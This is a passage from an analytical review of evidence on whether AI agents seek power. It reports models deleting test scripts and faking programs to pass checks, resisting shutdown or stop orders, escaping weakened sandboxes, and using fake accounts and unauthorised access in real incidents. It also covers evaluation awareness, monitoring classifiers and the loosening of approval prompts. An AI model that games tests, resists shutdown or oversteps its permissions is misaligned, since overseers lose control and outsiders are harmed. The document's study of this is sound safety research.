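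Some models cheated on the tests more than others. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after 15 turns of failing to configure a server. GPT-5 mini could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that returned the answers the tests checked for. Neither action gave the agent anything it could use in another job.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents moved around a grid, used energy at every step and died when they ran out. The prompt listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but did not tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source.

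GPT-4o attacked in 83% of these trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the simulation a game. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per condition, so this is a drop from five attacks to one. If the wording had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under either wording, and neither Claude model attacked.

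These agents had no task to finish, so overreach can't explain the attacks. Energy is useful for almost anything an agent might do in such a world, as the theorems would lead us to expect. But a language model without a goal may also continue a kind of survival story common in its training data when the prompt describes starving agents and an attack action.

### Avoiding shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model in a message that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

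These results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three models by telling them that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when the prompt said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in that case.

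Thorstad concludes that the study gives little support to predictions of catastrophe. It covers one harmless task, and stubborn resistance came mainly from one of the thirteen models. A defender of instrumental convergence can answer that a clear instruction may outweigh an agent's reason to avoid shutdown without removing that reason. This seems right, but the reason in this experiment was an unfinished list of maths problems, and the study doesn't show that any model would resist without such a list.

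Masumori and Ikegami tested a similar conflict by telling agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. Three of the eight models complied every time in both conditions. Even these made only about half as much progress through the poison as on the safe path, which suggests that they died on the way. Refusing may therefore have made no difference to the user, because an agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure.

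In *SysAdmin*, a threat to terminate any agent that passed fewer than 70% of its tests did not increase power-seeking. The rate was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded to the threat by going back to repair jobs it had failed, and openly gave the threshold as its reason, which is a kind of self-preservation, but a desirable one.

The same agents were much less cooperative when ordered to stop. The order included a security code from their original instructions, but GPT-5.2 refused it in about 40% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 60% to 70%. Opus argued that an attacker could have copied the code, since the order arrived as a user message rather than a system message. That suspicion is reasonable given the risk of prompt injection, but it meant the agent would not stop when its operator asked. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include resisting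 termination, but they score these refusals separately, so their low power-seeking figures exclude them.

### Weakened sandboxes

Anthropic has tested what its models do when a flaw in their sandbox would let them escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, called Siren. Each scenario gives the model a routine job and leaves something that would help with it, such as a file or a credential, outside the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The prompts may stress urgency, but they never authorise the model to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the flawed one.

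Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the boundary, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned. Mythos 5 did it in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did it in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, though they still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32%.

When the system prompt described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added auto mode, whose classifier had caught most of the dangerous commands in the experiment described earlier, and a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

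Anthropic warns that these rates do not predict how often such behaviour happens in real use. The scenarios are designed to be tempting, which should raise the rates, but the models may also recognise them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate set of audits in which Mythos 5.2 appeared to make a choice partly because it suspected a test in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

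A model's suspicion that it is being tested could hide how often it would otherwise misuse outside resources. Suppose it never misuses them when it suspects a test, and its overall rate of misuse is 1.6%. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, it misuses them in 2.8% of the others. If it suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, a deliberately extreme assumption, that rate would be 40%. As cheema points out, Anthropic's system card offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributes to the low rates.

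Anthropic thinks training on examples of respecting boundaries may have contributed to the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they are more aware of being evaluated.

An agent can also be more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. An agent that attacks a target it believes to be simulated may be doing what its task requires, based on wrong information about which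 systems it can reach.

### Incidents with real consequences

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious as those four. That search did not cover an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Overreach can therefore involve deception and harm to outsiders even if the agent has no goal beyond its task.

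METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private incident reports. Its *Progress Report* (June 2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents "taking egregious actions to gain long-term power". The incident of July 2026 fits the same pattern. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another and reached the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how they were scored.

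METR's June statement is stronger evidence than a low benchmark score, because it draws on agents doing real work and METR put little weight on artificial tests. It can't rule out power-seeking that nobody noticed. But METR found that the most capable agents were weak at stealth and relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes them easier to monitor. In the same report, METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

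### Instrumental convergence or training for success

This evidence can be read as instrumental convergence already happening on a small scale. Agents from several companies, on unrelated tasks, have used other teams' budgets, undue privileges and files outside their sandboxes. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless, so usefulness clearly influenced them. Even without a lasting desire for power, an agent could work out afresh in every session that more access would help, and it would do so more often as its tasks became longer and harder.

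The other reading is that developers have trained agents to succeed at tasks by whatever means the scoring allows. Fake programs and deleted test scripts fit this explanation well, since they improve a score without giving the agent more options. It would also explain why similar models behave so differently, as each company trains on different tasks and penalises different shortcuts. The theorems do little to explain such differences. They rely on counting possible goals, and Thorstad objected that the count matters only if training could easily have produced those goals.

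If training a model by rewarding success were enough to produce power-seeking, more such training should produce more power-seeking. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that look for signs of six behaviours, including evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted conduct. A judging model scores each answer, and the result is the percentage of answers that show reasoning towards these behaviours.

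| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38% |
| After 200 steps of rewards for answers that a program can check | 46% |
| At the end of the reward training | 12% |

The decline counts against a simple link between reward and power-seeking. Harmful-sounding prompts did not explain it, and a larger version of the model also ended lower than it began. However, two judging models agreed on only 55% of answers at the peak, so the rise to 46% is less certain than the final drop. Alparslan and colleagues measured what the model wrote, and a model can write about evading shutdown without attempting it. A model rewarded for correct answers to maths problems may also learn little about permissions, because it usually gains nothing by exceeding them.

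The two readings are compatible on overreach, because an agent trained to succeed by any means has a goal, and the forbidden credential helps it reach that goal. They differ over whether the agent will also gather things it doesn't need yet. So far there is little sign of this, which favours the explanation from training. But most of these tests last for one short session, after which the agent can't use anything it has gathered, so even the theorems predict little hoarding. Azarm and colleagues therefore propose tests that run for days or weeks, which would give an agent time to build up control over its environment and use it.

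## Whether commercial pressure widens what agents can reach

In a test, the experimenters decide how long an agent runs and what it can access. In ordinary use, the companies that sell and buy agents decide, and they have commercial reasons to be generous. An agent that waits for permission wastes its user's time, and an agent without access to the billing system can't send invoices. We might therefore expect competition to widen the reachable set steadily. That expectation combines three claims, which researchers can measure separately:

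- Companies are giving agents more kinds of action.
- Fewer actions need a person's consent.
- Agents are running for longer unattended.

A new kind of action adds arrows to an agent's graph. Dropping a consent requirement makes an existing arrow easier to follow but adds no new ones. A longer run lets the agent follow more arrows in a row.

### More tools that change things

Stein collected the 177,436 agent tools described earlier from servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, usually for a single service. A calendar server might offer one tool that reads appointments and another that adds them. Most large agent developers support the standard, so one server can work with many companies' agents.

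Stein sorted the tools by what they do and by whether they confine the agent to one environment:

| Class of tool | Narrow-purpose example | General-purpose example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Search the internet |
| Reasoning: analyses data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | Check the accessibility of any website |
| Action: changes something outside the model | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

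Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action capabilities, such as controlling a browser or running arbitrary code. General-purpose tools widen an agent's reach the most, because nobody can list in advance what a mouse click might do.

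General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of all published servers, so the shift came mainly from which servers people chose to install. This is consistent with commercial demand for agents that can act, but curious developers trying out new tools would produce the same pattern.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, not the calls an agent makes. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. The figures also leave out ready-made connectors in chatbots, so they may mostly reflect what developers are testing. A language model classified the tools and servers. Human experts agreed with it on 81% of tools when judging whether they read, reason or act, but on only 72% of servers when judging generality. The nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is therefore less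 certain than the much larger rise in action tools.

The number of public tools grew 36-fold in about a year, but what any one agent can reach did not necessarily grow as much. Many tools do similar things, and an agent with a command line, a network connection and the right credential may be able to do the same things without them. A new tool adds most to what an agent can reach when the agent lacks one of these three.

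Tools are also becoming easier to make. The share of new MCP servers with detectable help from a coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein warns that agents that write their own tools could expand their capabilities without waiting for a human developer.

### Fewer requests for consent

Most of the evidence on consent comes from Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

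This compares new users with experienced ones, so it doesn't show that auto-approval became more common over time. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February, when the results came out. People who work that way may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it next stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work. Monitoring can catch a long job that is going wrong, but it would have helped little at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

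When it announced the new default in August 2026, Anthropic published figures on users' settings and habits:

- As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. This share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. The effect is nearly the same, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can.
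- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.
- The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier was up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March.

Many users had therefore stopped giving meaningful consent before Anthropic changed anything. From 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the tokens the classifier used, which removed a small financial reason to keep approving actions manually. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and that it would email enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

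Vorwerck reports in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues report a larger change for OpenAI's Codex, which stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 requests for approval led to only three questions to the user, which is consistent with that figure.

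According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a stored workflow relies on them. Six months earlier, Anthropic had described such questions as an important kind of oversight. In its data from that time, 12% of Claude's stops were to request missing credentials or access, and another 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

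### Longer runs for a few users

Anthropic found that the turn length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

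The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers from this that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, companies could let agents do more unattended without waiting for a better model.

Jellyfish, which sells software analytics, has data from Claude Code users at other companies. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* puts the corresponding figure at 94 minutes. The figure stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, spiked above 150 with Opus 4.7, then settled near 90 by late April 2026. Jellyfish concludes that new models are increasing how long agents run, but after the spike, Opus 4.7 was back within the range of Opus 4.6.

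The difference between 45 and 94 minutes isn't evidence of growth either, because the two companies define a turn differently and Jellyfish includes idle time. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. Another only checked on something every ten minutes. An agent that spends an hour waiting for results reaches no more states than one that gets them immediately.

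Counting actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Permissions mostly restrict how a task is done, such as which commands the agent runs, and people made only 20% of those decisions, compared with about 70% of the decisions about what to do.

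The share of sessions devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, also grew, from 14% to 21%. In the auth.ts example, this work falls in the part of the graph beyond Repaired, where mistakes can affect a company's customers.

These figures leave out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so they may miss much of the growth in unattended work. Other companies may be more cautious. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in.

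### Why companies remove prompts

Approval prompts limit how long an agent can work alone. In OpenAI's snapshot, about one action in 14 would have needed a person's approval. If an agent took one action every ten seconds, it would run for a little over two minutes on average before it had to ask under manual approval, and for about nine hours under Auto-review.

An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. If it had needed approval as often as in the illustration, it would have made about 180 requests, and the first would have stopped it until someone woke up and responded.

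Trębacz and colleagues say that users frustrated by approval prompts switch to Full Access, approve commands they don't understand, or write rules that are too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that began with "python". One person's rule always let Codex start another copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox turned off. A vendor that insists on frequent prompts may therefore end up with users whose agents have no effective limits.

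Evidence that fewer prompts raise output is weaker. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but it does not explain how it made the comparison. These users chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive, or they may be submitting smaller pull requests. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft that linked the adoption of coding agents to sustained increases in merged pull requests. That supports using agents, but doesn't show whether removing the prompts increases output further.

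Jellyfish found that the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as the shortest 90%. These long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with a median of one minute, so their output per minute was probably lower. Long runs are commercially useful because nobody has to watch them, even if the agent works no faster.

Vendors seem to match each other's features. Someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Automated approval spread similarly. Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review in April. In October, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in its coding assistant, Copilot. With this feature, a language model approves clearly safe requests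 and sends the rest to the user.

This sequence doesn't prove that competition was the cause, because all three companies had the same problem with prompts. The engineer at Nuro had started building his own version before auto mode existed. Rivals have also been quicker to copy the feature than to make it the default. Codex still sends approval requests to the user unless someone changes the setting, and Copilot users have to select assisted permissions unless an administrator makes it their default.

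Trębacz and colleagues hope people will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, but they say people can't yet. Replacing the reviewer is a small step compared with giving agents those permissions.

### Fewer prompts and tighter checks

Giving an agent more autonomy can reduce what it can reach. If a user has allowed every Python command, Claude Code in manual mode runs any Python program without asking, including one that deletes files or uploads them. When the user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends this rule until the user switches back, and the classifier reviews the command instead. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, still apply in auto mode.

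This user consents to fewer actions, but a reviewer now checks more of what the agent does. The same is true of someone who used to bypass all permission checks. For a user who had no broad rules and read every prompt carefully, the new default is looser. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, but it is still a soft limit.

OpenAI made a similar pair of changes to Codex in August, when it retired its strictest approval setting but also tightened the sandbox. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, the Linux sandbox now blocks file access requests when it can't determine whether the policy allows them. Some of these requests previously went through.

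An agent's reach can also grow while its approval settings stay the same. If a company connects its agent to a customer database, for example, the agent can reach records that it couldn't before. The number of approval prompts is therefore a poor measure of reach.

### What customers ask for

Developers want limits as well as convenience. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked what would make the developers willing to give agents more autonomy and sorted 175 of the answers into overlapping categories:

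| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% |
| Agents that show what they are doing and why | 35% |
| Agents that stay within permissions and other limits | 34% |
| Mistakes that people can limit or undo | 19% |

In 104 answers (59%), respondents asked for agents to be observable, bounded or reversible as a condition for giving them more autonomy. Customers may therefore let a vendor's agents do more if the vendor meets these conditions, so demand for limits can help expand what agents do as well as restrain it.

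How often developers mention limits also depends on which question they are asked. Among 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Reliability came up in over 60% of answers to each question. A company that builds what its customers request most often will therefore put reliability first.

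Developers were less cautious in practice than their answers suggested. Although 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, most commonly access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that these developers used more safeguards to compensate.

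Pressure can also come from employers. One developer complained that the AI's long code changes created more work than they saved, and wrote that "we are very pressured to use it". The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts of their behaviour, and 79% of them used Claude Code, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

Companies can overrule individual users. Administrators can disable auto mode in Claude Code, and GitHub lets them block the setting that allows everything without also blocking assisted permissions. Companies can also use such controls to loosen limits, as Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

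The customers that Vorwerck interviewed did keep some restrictions. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Gusto, a business software company, sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that limits what agents can do with the tools, and one of its engineers switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most.

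Anthropic's data from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents, also suggests that safeguards are common. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A model made these judgements and tended to overestimate human involvement. Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which usually give an agent more opportunities to go wrong.

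### Insurers and the law

If an insurer won't cover the damage an agent does, its owner has a stronger reason to restrict it. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wordings that most insurers use. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the office this year introduced an optional exclusion from general liability policies for losses arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute". The version that Carrier Management (2026) describes applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.

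A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says insurers are increasingly asking state regulators to let them use three such exclusions. It is less clear how many customers this affects. Insurance News reports that the 2026 policy renewals were expected to give the first real indication. Jones Day points out that cyber and property policies may still cover some of the losses.

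An exclusion of this kind applies equally to an agent confined to one folder and an agent with administrator rights, so a company gains no cover by tightening permissions. Lower premiums for narrower access would reward companies for doing so. To offer them, insurers would need to know what each agent could do and what it had done, which is easier to establish if agents have their own identities.

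The law can both restrict and widen what agents can reach. Amazon's lawsuit threatened Perplexity's agent with exclusion for months, but the appeals court then ruled in Perplexity's favour. In Claude Code, organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode by default. Their users can still switch to auto mode or bypass permissions, so this restores a default without removing any options.

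Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate highly consequential actions, such as large financial transfers. Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its evidence on inattentive reviewers supports it. The two positions are compatible, since people are more likely to read a few important requests carefully than hundreds of routine ones.

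Publicized accidents do not always make vendors more cautious. Anthropic loosened its default the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Microsoft narrowed its agent's credentials after incidents in its own systems.

### Whether the change is steady

What agents can reach has widened unevenly. Vendors relaxed consent requirements in steps, on dates they chose. The longest runs grew for a few months, declined, and later levelled off in a different set of data. The share of Claude Code users with their own shell rules rose steadily by one percentage point a week, but at that rate it would pass 100% in about a year, so it has to slow down. Growth in general-purpose tools may also be slowing. Stein's fitted curve levels off at 55% of downloads, but the uncertainty range runs from 50% to 100%, so the trend could be over or still in its early stages.

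The evidence is also narrow. Anthropic supplied most of the figures on consent and run length, and published several of them to promote its new default. Jellyfish is independent of Anthropic but also studied Claude Code. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern of broad rules and routine approvals, so the pattern is less likely to be unique to Claude Code, but they come from its own staff. Only Stein's data covers tools for many vendors' agents, and it too is mostly about software development.

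The best-supported conclusion is that coding agents now need a person's consent for far fewer actions, partly because of commercial pressure. Stein's download figures also suggest that people are giving agents more powerful tools. We can't infer from either finding how much more a typical agent can reach, because a classifier or a stricter sandbox may make up for the removal of approval prompts. Measuring that would require tracking the credentials, network destinations and writable folders available to agents in the same companies over several years.
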